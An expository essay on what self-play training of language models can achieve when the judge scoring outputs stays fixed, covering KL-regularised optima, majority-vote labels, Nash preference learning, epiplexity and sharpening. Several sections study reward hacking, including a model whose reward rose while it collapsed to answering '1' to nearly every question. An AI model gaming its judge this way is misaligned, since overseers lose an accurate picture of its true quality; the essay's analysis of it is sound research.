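# What self-play can and cannot add when the judge stays fixed

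## The self-play loop and the question of the fixed judge

Self-play trains an AI system on experience that the system generates itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define it by an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. For example, a chess program plays both colours and learns from who won. The idea goes back at least to TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, where *SPADE* (2026) begins its short history of the method. Researchers have since applied self-play to language models, and the term has broadened. Here it covers any training in which the model, or copies of it, supplies the opponents, tasks or rival answers that it learns from.

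A judge also has to score the results. It can be the rules of chess, a program that runs code, a second language model, or the model being trained. Often the judge stays fixed throughout training. Does the model then gain real ability, or does it only learn to score well with that judge?

The evidence on self-play with a fixed judge is mixed. DeepMind's AlphaZero, presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), started from random play, given only the rules, and was superhuman at chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a language model on its own verdicts about school mathematics, with its written reasoning suppressed. The share of its answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were right stayed near 20%.

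Training raised the score in both cases, as intended. But the rules of chess are an exact judge, because the result of a game is exactly what the designers of a chess program care about, whereas a model's rating of an answer only estimates what the designers want.

### One round of the loop

A round starts with the policy, which is the model treated as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The policy produces some outputs and the judge scores them. A training algorithm then shifts probability towards the outputs that scored well, and the updated policy starts the next round. In a game program, each output is a whole game in which the same network chooses the moves for both sides. A language model might instead produce four answers to one arithmetic question, each with its own score.

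In self-play, unlike in training on a fixed set of text, the policy generates its own training data, so each change in the policy also changes what it learns from next. This can work as a curriculum, with opponents and problems getting harder as the policy improves. It can also amplify a small bias over successive rounds.

Besides the policy, three parts of this loop can change. The opponent can be the current policy or an older copy. The tasks can come from a fixed list or from a second role, the proposer, which writes problems for the solver to attempt. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes a loop with a proposer. The proposer writes a small program and an input, a deterministic environment runs the program to get the correct output, a filter determines whether the problem enters the training pool, and the solver then tries to predict the output. The proposer gets a higher reward when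 the solver struggles, so the problems change from round to round while the environment that determines the answers stays the same. The third part that can change is the judge. The question is what changes to the policy, opponent and tasks can achieve while the judge stays fixed.

The field's terms often don't show which judge a system uses. In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) call a process self-improvement if it runs without continuing human annotation and each round builds on the last. They explicitly allow outside verifiers, teacher models and reward models. So two systems can both count as self-improving even if one checks its work with a proof checker and the other relies on its own judgment.

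### How a score changes a model

The training methods come from the wider practice of adapting language models after their first training on text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) covers this practice.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called the reward for each, and adjusts its policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. For a language model, the action is usually a whole response, which receives a single reward. Common methods sample several responses to the same prompt and compare each reward with the group's average, so a response that scores above average becomes more likely, regardless of why it scored well.

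A reward model is a neural network that produces such numbers. Developers collect human comparisons between pairs of responses and train the network to predict which one people prefer. It can then score responses that no person has read, which saves human effort, but its scores may be unreliable for responses unlike any in its training data.

A language model used as a judge needs no such training. The designers give an existing model the question, one or more responses and grading instructions, and use its verdict as the score. Lambert notes that such judges tend to score lower than purpose-built reward models on benchmarks for reward models.

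Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against a frozen reference copy of the model. In self-play, the policy typically writes both responses and the judge decides which one is chosen.

Most of these methods also hold the policy near its starting point, with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute the divergence, take the responses that the policy now writes and average the logarithm of how much likelier each has become than it was under the reference model. A response that is now a thousand times likelier contributes about 6.9. Training then maximises

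average judge score − β × KL divergence from the reference model,

where the designer picks β. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small one lets it chase the score.

The penalty limits how far the policy moves, which is a poor guide to harm because a policy can change a lot without harm where the judge is accurate. As Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, even a small change can do damage if the judge misscores outputs similar to those the model already produces.

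### Judge score and true quality

Write J for the average score that the judge gives the policy's outputs, and U for their true quality, meaning what the designers want whether or not the judge measures it. On a set of mathematics questions, J could be the share of answers the judge accepts and U the share that are correct. The difference J − U is then the judge–truth gap. Over a stretch of training,

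change in J = change in U + change in (J − U).

This identity holds for any two quantities and proves nothing about either, but it separates two parts of a rise in score. The first term is the part of the gain that true quality matches, and the second is the part it does not. When the second term is positive, the policy is engaged in judge exploitation, which the literature mostly calls reward hacking.

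Suppose a model answers 100 questions and the judge accepts 60 of the answers, 50 of them right and 10 wrong. After training, the judge accepts 80. The model may now get 70 right, with 10 errors still accepted, or it may still get 50 right and have learned to write 30 errors that the judge accepts. The score rises from 60 to 80 in both cases, so nobody could tell from the training curve alone which had happened.

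Wahi observes that the gap means little unless J and U share a scale, and that a badly calibrated judge can be harmless. For example, a judge that added the same bonus to every answer would show a large gap but still rank all answers correctly. Growth in the gap since the start of training is therefore more informative than its size, and Wahi recommends reporting J and U separately. An average can also hide how individual answers score. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) defines a hack at the level of a single answer, as a program that scores high on the training tests and low on a fuller set of held-out tests.

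Splitting a gain in J into its two terms requires a held-out check, which is a measurement of U that the judge never sees and training never uses. The requirement is strict because anything that steers training becomes part of J. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) makes the argument for closed systems in general. The observer who cares about real performance is outside such a system, so the learner has to rely on an internal proxy for what the observer wants. Reinforcement learning is good at correcting behaviour based on feedback, but it cannot correct the feedback itself.

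Much of what is called evaluation falls short of that standard. Yang and colleagues propose building automatic evaluation into the loop and using its results to guide later rounds. That may well be useful engineering, but it also makes the evaluation one more thing the system can learn to satisfy, so somebody still needs a check outside the loop.

Testing the judge before training also helps, up to a point. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) notes that a "self-rewarding policy learns only what its judge rewards", and therefore compared its judges with human ratings of written arguments. The smaller judge picked the human favourite in 78.5% of the pairs on which it reached a verdict. The figure was 93.3% where people's preference was strongest and 55%, close to chance, on near-ties. But these results describe one collection of arguments. Training moves the policy towards whatever scores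 well, which may include kinds of answer that the collection doesn't contain, and the test doesn't measure the judge's accuracy on those.

A partly independent check can still catch some of a judge's errors. Lambert describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of human preferences in two, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against only one of the models. At first the policy's scores rose on both, but by roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the training reward model had stopped carrying over to the other. The second reward model could reveal quirks specific to the first, but not a taste that the human raters shared, since both halves of the data would contain it.

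The held-out check is an answer key for arithmetic and a hidden set of tests for code. An essay or a piece of advice has no answer key, so U is essentially the opinion of careful people, which is expensive to get and can be wrong. Wahi advises stating what the independent measure covers and not treating it as an oracle.

### The kinds of judge, and what keeps them fixed

The judges that researchers have used run roughly from the most exact to the least:

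- The rules of a game, which settle who won.
- A program that checks answers, for instance by running code. Its verdict is exact for whatever it tests.
- A set of human examples. In SPIN, a method from 2024, the model learns to tell its own outputs from human demonstrations, and so to write more like the demonstrations.
- A frozen language model that grades what the policy writes, sometimes after hearing from an opposing critic.
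- The model itself, either as a grader of its own answers, as in the Self-Rewarding Language Models of 2024, or through a vote among them.

Beyond these lies the co-adapted judge, which receives further training as the policy improves.

"Fixed" means different things across this list. In the strict sense, a judge is fixed if the same input gets the same score, or the same distribution of scores, at every point in training. Game rules meet this definition, and so does a language model with frozen weights and unchanged instructions. In *SCOPE* (2026), for example, a task-writer, a solver and a judge all start as the same base model. The task-writer and the solver then train, while the judge stays frozen and both writes and applies the grading criteria. A frozen judge's error rate can still change during training, because it depends on the answers being judged, and the policy keeps changing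 those.

With a set of human examples, the target stays fixed. The model in training compares its own outputs with the examples, so the comparison changes whenever the model does.

In the loosest sense, a judge is fixed if its procedure stays the same. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives a general scheme for training with a proposer and a solver, in which the reward is a function R(q, a; S) of the task q, the answer a and the solver S. The judge is fixed in the strict sense if the reward doesn't depend on S. Otherwise, the verdict on the same answer can change as the solver trains, even if the formula stays the same.

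Majority vote is the main case. The model answers one question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every response that matches it receives the reward. The rule never changes, but an answer that receives the reward early in training can lose it later because the model's most common answer has changed.

Drawing more samples does not fix this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors caused by a small sample from errors that arise because the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model's chance of being right is at least γ below one half. The majority vote of m samples is then wrong with probability at least 1 − e^(−2mγ²), which approaches certainty as m grows. For a model that is right 30% of the time, a vote of three is wrong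 in 78% of cases and a vote of fifteen in 95%. Extra samples make the label more consistent, but nobody without the answer key can tell from that consistency whether the label is right.

Training can then reinforce the error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong answer wins the vote, the responses that gave it earn the reward, the answer becomes more common, and it wins the next vote by a larger margin. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an extreme case from one run with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which ended up answering "1" to practically every question. Its training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose answer is 1.

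Votes do not always end this way, and training on them often recovers most of the gain that true labels would give. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a convincing reason. Each update combines the effects of hundreds of questions on one shared set of weights, and at ordinary batch sizes a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. If the wrong labels push the weights in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel. In the first training batch of the paper's main model, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, and to a first approximation the update still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of them.

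Errors don't cancel when they share a direction, and answering "1" to everything is an extreme case of this. Wilson and colleagues tested the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base at its starting point and found that the votes pointed the same way as the true labels, so failure was not inevitable from the start. But training on votes and training on true labels can agree at each step and still give different results over a whole run. In their longer comparison, on a larger model, training on votes improved performance on held-out questions, but training on true labels improved it more.

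## The endpoint that a fixed judge sets in advance

If the judge and the questions are fixed, we can calculate the endpoint of training before it starts. The calculation below covers a single question and assumes perfect optimisation, meaning that the policy can represent any distribution over answers and training finds the best one. Real training falls short of this ideal, and some of the shortfalls matter later.

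### The best policy against one score

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy gives to answer y, and J(y) the judge's score for that answer. Written out in full, the penalised score that training maximises over policies π is

Σ π(y) J(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)].

Since J(y) equals β log exp(J(y)/β), both sums fit under one logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(J(y)/β))].

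The inner denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Call its sum Z, and divide by Z to get a proper policy:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(J(y)/β) / Z.

The quantity to maximise is now β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof, but the result is much older. Physicists know π* as the Boltzmann distribution, control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

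Training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its score, then rescales the results to sum to one. At β = 1, if one answer scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. An answer that starts with probability zero stays at zero, no matter how well it would have scored. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this a limit of coverage.

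### More rounds against the same judge

Now suppose that each round starts from the policy the last one produced, and that the penalty measures distance from that policy instead of from π₀. Every round multiplies by the same factor again. After k rounds,

π_k(y) is proportional to π₀(y) exp(kJ(y)/β).

A single round with the penalty weight cut to β/k would give exactly the same policy as k rounds at β. For example, ten rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. In this idealised setting, more rounds against the same judge only optimise the same score more strongly. As k grows, all the probability ends up on the highest-scoring answer that the starting policy could produce.

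The result depends on updating the reference model. If the penalty stays tied to the original model, further rounds only bring the policy closer to π*, where it stops changing. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) therefore treats the choice of reference as a way to control what training optimises. Keeping the reference fixed optimises the penalised score, while updating it every round optimises the score without the penalty.

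*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long training runs in which the penalty for moving away from the reference model came to dominate and updates shrank, so the developers periodically reset the reference to a recent copy of the policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that other recent projects have dropped the penalty altogether for tasks with rule-based rewards. Training can also push a model towards high scores without reinforcement learning. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeatedly retraining a model on its own outputs, as selected by a reward model, maximises the expected reward.

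In a small example, a question has three possible answers. The starting policy gives the correct one with probability 0.2, a plainly wrong one with probability 0.7, and a plausible but wrong one with probability 0.1. The judge scores the correct answer 1, the plainly wrong one 0, and the plausible one 1.5, which is higher than the correct answer. β is 1, and each round restarts from the last policy. The final column shows how often the policy would be correct if the judge also gave the plausible error 0.

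| Rounds | Correct | Plainly wrong | Plausible but wrong | Average score | Correct, with an exact judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 1.37 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.49 | 1.00 |

With one fixed judge, accuracy rises from 0.20 to 0.35 in two rounds. After four rounds it is almost back to 0.20, and after ten it is close to zero. The average score rises throughout.

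The problem starts in the first round, before accuracy falls. The plainly wrong answer loses 0.29 of probability, and the plausible error gains more of it (0.16) than the correct answer does (0.12). Accuracy still improves because the correct answer also gains from the plainly wrong one. Once the plainly wrong answer has no probability left to lose, the plausible error can grow only at the expense of the correct answer.

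The turning point follows from the formula, under which an answer becomes more common while its score is above the policy's current average and less common once the average rises above its score. Here the correct answer scores 1. If k is treated as continuous, the average passes 1 at k ≈ 1.76, where accuracy peaks at about 0.36. More generally, accuracy on a question rises as long as the policy's correct answers outscore its incorrect ones on average. With the same judge throughout, this condition can easily hold at the start of training, when most errors are crude, and no longer hold later. Experiments with frozen language models as judges have measured the same rise and fall in accuracy.

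Stopping at the peak or running a single round at β = 0.57 would solve the problem. But the score doesn't show where the peak is, so finding it requires a held-out check.

The equivalence between many gentle rounds and one aggressive round also holds only approximately in practice, because a neural network doesn't reach the exact optimum and where it ends up depends on the path training takes. On a summarisation task, Ackermann and colleagues found that periodically resetting the reference produced policies on which the reward model was more accurate. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a slightly different answer would score much worse, and that resets steer training towards flatter regions. They acknowledge that the reward model could still be wrong in a flat region.

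### Judges that compare two answers

Many judges estimate the probability that people would prefer one answer to another, instead of scoring each answer separately. If those probabilities come from an underlying score, little changes. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the chance that one answer beats another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their scores. For the three answers above, the plausible error beats the correct answer 62% of the time and the plainly wrong one 82% of the time. Without a penalty, the best policy is again to write the plausible error every time.

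But comparisons can also contain patterns that no score can reproduce. Suppose a judge prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors. To match these preferences, rock would have to score higher than itself. Such cycles can arise even when each rater is consistent. If one person ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

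With no top answer to aim for, training needs a different target. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem as a game between two policies. Each writes an answer, and its payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its answer to the other's. The target is a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time. In rock-paper-scissors, that policy plays each move a third of the time. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same target from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, where it is called the minimax winner. Such a policy always exists, even when no single answer beats all the others.

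An example from Munos and colleagues, given suitable numbers, shows what a single score loses. In this version, 30% of raters prefer paper to rock, 35% prefer rock to scissors, and 35% prefer scissors to paper. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. Across all raters, paper beats rock 65% of the time, while rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper 67.5% of the time each. A reward model fitted to these comparisons gives rock a slightly higher score than the other two, and a policy trained hard to maximize that score always writes rock, which loses to paper 65% of the time. The equilibrium policy writes rock and paper with probability 0.35 each and scissors with probability 0.30, and no other policy beats it more than half the time. If the first group grew to slightly more than a third of the raters, the reward-trained policy would switch entirely to paper, while the equilibrium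 would barely change.

That is an advantage where people want different things. It is less obviously useful for a question with one right answer, because a cycle there means the judge is making mistakes, and the equilibrium would spread probability over wrong answers too.

Finding the equilibrium might seem to need two models. Swamy and colleagues prove that one is enough. The game is symmetric, so two players that start out identical and learn by the same rule will receive the same updates and remain identical. In practice, the policy writes several answers, the judge compares them, and each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, apply this idea to language models under the name SPPO. Their update has a familiar form:

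new probability is proportional to old probability × exp(η × win rate against the current policy),

where η sets the step size and plays the part of 1/β. The win rate has replaced the score. A comparison judge can therefore be fixed in the strict sense, with the same verdict on the same pair every time, and still reward an answer differently from one round to the next. Rock earns full marks against a policy that writes scissors and nothing against a policy that writes paper.

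This moving reward makes the endpoint harder to reach. If the policy writes mostly rock, paper wins and spreads, then scissors, then rock again. Swamy and colleagues prove their guarantee for the average of the policies over all rounds, while the latest policy may keep circling. They saw this in a simulated four-legged robot whose final position in each attempt lost to positions a little further round a circle. The robot kept moving round the circle during training, and only its average behaviour matched the equilibrium. In a simpler test with three options and cyclic preferences, their method found the equilibrium almost exactly, whereas training on a reward model typically ended with a single option.

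Storing and running an average over dozens of language models takes a lot of memory and compute, so developers want the last policy to be good on its own. Munos and colleagues achieve this by adding a KL penalty and changing the opponent. Their method, Nash-MD, compares the current policy's answers with those of a blend of the current policy and the original one. With the penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium. In the idealised case where each probability can be set freely, the KL divergence between that equilibrium and the latest policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T rounds, where τ is the weight of the penalty. In their summarisation experiment, with a larger language model as the judge, a policy trained against one such blend beat a policy trained by pure self-play in 59% of comparisons.

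Later work has found other weaknesses in plain self-play. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple version converges, but also identifies a possible stability problem and changes the update to address it. *S-SPPO* (2026) traces a different failure to the judge. When the judge confidently prefers one of two answers that mean the same thing, the policy learns from noise and degenerates.

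All these methods look for an equilibrium of the judge's preferences, and that equilibrium is only as good as the judge. In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested how much SPPO could improve a model using a fixed judge, PairRM, a small model with 0.4 billion parameters. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model compares answers with those of a reference system, with a correction for length. Before SPPO, the model won 17% of comparisons. SPPO raised that to 25%, 27% and 29% over three rounds, but none of the next six rounds beat the third. With a penalty for moving away from the original model, the win rate after three rounds was 35%.

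They attribute the decline to over-optimisation of PairRM, which fits the three-answer example well. But the benchmark is only partly independent of PairRM, because it also relies on a language model, which may share some of PairRM's preferences.

### What self-play can still change

The judge and the starting policy determine the endpoint for a given question, but not how long it takes to get there. With a larger step or a smaller penalty, the policy moves just as far in fewer rounds. The choice of opponent also affects the speed. Swamy and colleagues prove that when one policy clearly beats all others, the error of their self-play method after T rounds shrinks roughly as 1/T, compared with 1/√T in general.

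Training may also never reach this endpoint. The formula assumes that the judge scores every possible answer, but a real run scores only the answers the policy produces. Shu and colleagues show that if a correct answer has probability p, it takes on the order of 1/p samples to put most of the probability on it. If a stored set of samples lacks an answer, repeated training on that set can't supply it, but drawing new samples from the improved policy can if the answer has become more likely.

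Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, work out what limited sampling does to a whole training run. In each round the model attempts n questions, an exact checker keeps the correct answers, and the model trains on those. With unlimited samples, one round would be enough to make every answer correct, which plainly doesn't happen in practice. With limited samples and current accuracy x, only about nx answers survive the check. Leaving out some small corrections, their guarantee for the next round is

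next accuracy ≥ 1 − a/√(nx),

where a is a constant that depends on the model and on how much confidence the guarantee should carry.

If a/√n = 0.3, for example, a model that starts at 20% accuracy is guaranteed at least 33% after one round, then 48% and 57%, with the guarantee levelling off near 62%. The guarantee rises each round because a better model produces more correct answers to train on. A model that starts at 10% is guaranteed only 5%, so the theory doesn't guarantee any improvement. The dividing line is at about 11%. Four times as many questions per round would lower it to about 2% and raise the level where the guarantee settles to about 84%. These figures are guaranteed minimums, so a model that starts below the line may still improve. But even with an exact checker, reaching the endpoint depends on the model's starting ability and the number of questions it attempts.

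Self-play can also change the tasks, which the derivation doesn't cover because it takes the list of questions as given. The derivation also treats each question separately, as though the policy could adjust its answers to one without affecting the others. But a neural network uses the same weights for every question, so practice on one can change its answers to another.

Suppose the model gets a hard problem right once in a million attempts. With a score of 1 for the right answer, 0 for anything else and β = 1, the formula needs only 14 rounds to make the right answer as likely as not. But training would need around a million attempts to produce that answer even once. If practice on easier problems first raises the success rate to one in a hundred, around a hundred attempts would be enough. This practice improves the starting policy for the hard problem while the checker stays the same.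 The formula can't predict that improvement because it doesn't account for how learning carries over between questions.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with the same number of questions per round, moving from easy to hard questions gives a better guarantee than training on a fixed mixture. The proof assumes that the model starts with enough ability, each round has enough questions, and difficulty rises in moderate steps. Their experiments on a graph puzzle and on standard mathematics benchmarks support the analysis.

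A proposer that invents tasks goes further than a curriculum, because its questions don't come from a fixed list. Training then maximises the average score over a different set of questions in each round, so no single endpoint can be calculated in advance. Gains can therefore be much larger than in the three-answer example, at least when the judge is exact. If the judge misscores certain kinds of task, a proposer whose reward depends on the judge's verdicts may produce more and more of those tasks.

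## How a closed loop can gain ability without new data

Self-play with a fixed judge can improve a model even when it runs for weeks without new outside data. A theorem in information theory, the data processing inequality, appears to prove that the model can't end up with more information than it and the judge held between them at the start.

### The objection from information theory

The theorem is the data processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the world, X the data that a system holds, and Y anything the system computes from X, with or without the help of random numbers. Then

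I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose a model's training text doesn't reveal who won a local election. The model can write a thousand essays on the question and train on them, but the essays contain no more information about the result than its weights did. A fixed judge can add only the information it holds itself. An answer key may add a lot, while a copy of the model adds nothing.

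A similar point holds in algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. By this measure AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, shogi and Go, learned almost nothing. The rules of the games and the learning algorithm fit in a short program, which, with its random seed, fully describes the trained network. Yet the network takes megabytes to store and plays at a superhuman level. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the classical measures give this odd result because they assume unlimited computation.

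The best move in a chess position follows from the rules, but working it out in full is far beyond any computer. Mathematics is similar. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a problem with a unique answer already contains all the information in that answer, so a model that fails on it may only lack the ability to extract it. The election result, however, doesn't follow from anything the model holds. The inequality therefore rules out learning new facts about the world in a closed loop, but not learning the consequences of what the system already has.

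### Structure for an observer with limited computation

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, epiplexity, of how much structure an observer with limited computation can extract from data. Take all the programs P that can assign a probability to any possible dataset within T steps. Each offers a way to describe a dataset X in two parts: the program itself, which is |P| bits long, and the details that it fails to predict, which take log₂ 1/P(X) bits. Let P* be the program with the shortest total description on average, that is, the one that minimises

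|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The epiplexity of X is then S_T(X) = |P*|, and its time-bounded entropy is H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]. Epiplexity measures the patterns worth learning, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random. A long run of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. A string of alternating 0s and 1s has very little of either.

Computation can increase both quantities, as a simple kind of program called a cellular automaton shows. It starts with a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and at every step sets each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule. Finzi and colleagues ran a rule for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

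| Rule | Behaviour | Model's progress | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Quickly learns to predict perfectly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Looks random | None | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Slow and continuing | Medium | High |

The three rules are equally short and ran for the same number of steps, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn.

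The amount of structure also depends on the observer. In another experiment with rule 54, models that could work through the intermediate rows did better once they had enough compute, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly. They had probably learned to run the rule step by step, which takes only a short program. Similarly, a chess player with unlimited computation would need only the rules, because it could search every line of play to the end, while players who can't do that benefit from knowing openings, piece values and tactics.

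Finzi and colleagues prove that a short program can greatly increase time-bounded entropy, the random-looking part. For structure, they prove only that the epiplexity of some datasets grows at least logarithmically with their size, and even that proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption. The evidence that self-play can create a great deal of structure therefore comes from measurements like the one for rule 54, and from AlphaZero itself.

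High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee usefulness on any given task. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with either the moves first or the final position first. The games with the final position first had higher epiplexity. After further training, the models that had learned from them were much better at evaluating positions but no better at chess puzzles. A closed loop could likewise produce plenty of learnable structure unrelated to what its designers want.

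### Recognising answers that the model rarely produces

A closed loop can also draw on ability that the model already has but rarely uses. Many models are better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the difference the generation–verification gap. Let a verifier g score the answers of a policy π, and shift the policy towards the answers that score well, for instance by discarding the rest. The gap is the resulting gain in true quality:

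gap(π, g) = U(π reweighted by g) − U(π).

Suppose a model gives 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones, then checks them and accepts 30 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. The accepted answers are 60% right, 20 points higher than the full set, and the model can gain about that much by training on them. For this to work, the answers must vary in quality, the model must tend to score the better ones higher when it checks them, and training must reproduce the accepted answers faithfully.

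Song and colleagues measured the gap for models that checked their own answers. On school mathematics, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly every checking method. With a reliable method, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with pre-training compute. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of small sudoku puzzles, and filtering added 17 points. Smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing, even though a sudoku solution is easy to check in principle. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every model, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either.

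Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) qualify the result on facts in *The Future of Facts*. They trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could state it. More training usually closed the gap, but training on unrelated facts reopened it. So a closed loop might recover facts that a model has half learned or half forgotten, but not facts it never saw. It might also fail to remove outdated facts. After training on a changed version of a fact, the models stated the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

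The gap also shrinks with repeated training. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on the models' own filtered answers, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. This took about as long for the 7-billion-parameter model as for the 72-billion-parameter one. In a separate comparison using the same verifier, the gap was smaller for stronger generators because their remaining errors were harder to spot, which may partly explain the decline. A frozen language model used as the judge may therefore help an improving policy less and less, even if the policy never learns to exploit it.

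### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe this kind of training as sharpening: it moves probability towards the responses that the starting model itself rates most highly. Their theory uses a simple rating, the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives to the whole response. This makes the judge fixed, so its endpoint follows from the earlier formula. Setting J(y) = log π₀(y) gives

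π*(y) is proportional to π₀(y)^(1 + 1/β),

and as β shrinks, all the probability moves to the model's most likely response.

Always choosing the most likely next word can miss the most likely complete response. Suppose a model starts with "A" 60% of the time and then picks one of three endings at random, so each of those responses has probability 0.2. The other 40% of the time it starts with "B" and always ends the same way, so that response has probability 0.4. Choosing word by word produces a response that starts with "A", even though the "B" response is more likely. Finding the most likely response can be intractable when responses are long, although computing the probability of any one response is easy. Sharpening does this search during training and stores the result in the weights.

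In their main result, Huang and colleagues bound the number of samples that search needs. They consider methods that learn about the starting model only by sampling responses and reading off their probabilities. They prove that, in the worst case, any such method needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C, the average over questions of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely response. If that probability is one in a thousand on every question, C is 1,000. A simple method that samples several responses to each question, keeps the most likely one, and fine-tunes the model on those it kept comes close to this minimum. Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can do better if the class of models has suitable structure.

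These guarantees assume that the network can represent the target distribution. They cover only whether training reaches the most likely response, which may be wrong. In tests with seven models and six tasks, picking the likeliest of 50 sampled responses often beat choosing word by word, so likelihood carries some information about quality. But when the most likely response is a mistake, sharpening makes that mistake more common.

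### New abilities or better odds?

Sharpening makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. To test whether training ever does more, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after training it solves one of them half the time and the other never. Its pass@1 rises from 10% to 25%, but its pass@64 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

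Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks answers, often against a key. RLVR shows what training can do when the judge is accurate, though it isn't full self-play because the problems usually come from a fixed list.

Several results show that training can make a model more likely to solve a problem on the first try without expanding the set of problems it can solve in many tries. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Song and colleagues saw the same pattern in their self-trained models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a plausible reason. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model gets no reward to learn from, so standard training teaches it nothing about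 the problems that most need new methods.

It argues that a curriculum can get past this limit. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that practice on solvable sub-tasks lets a model build longer chains of reasoning that the starting model lacked. Both fit the earlier point that practice on easy problems can improve the starting policy for a hard one.

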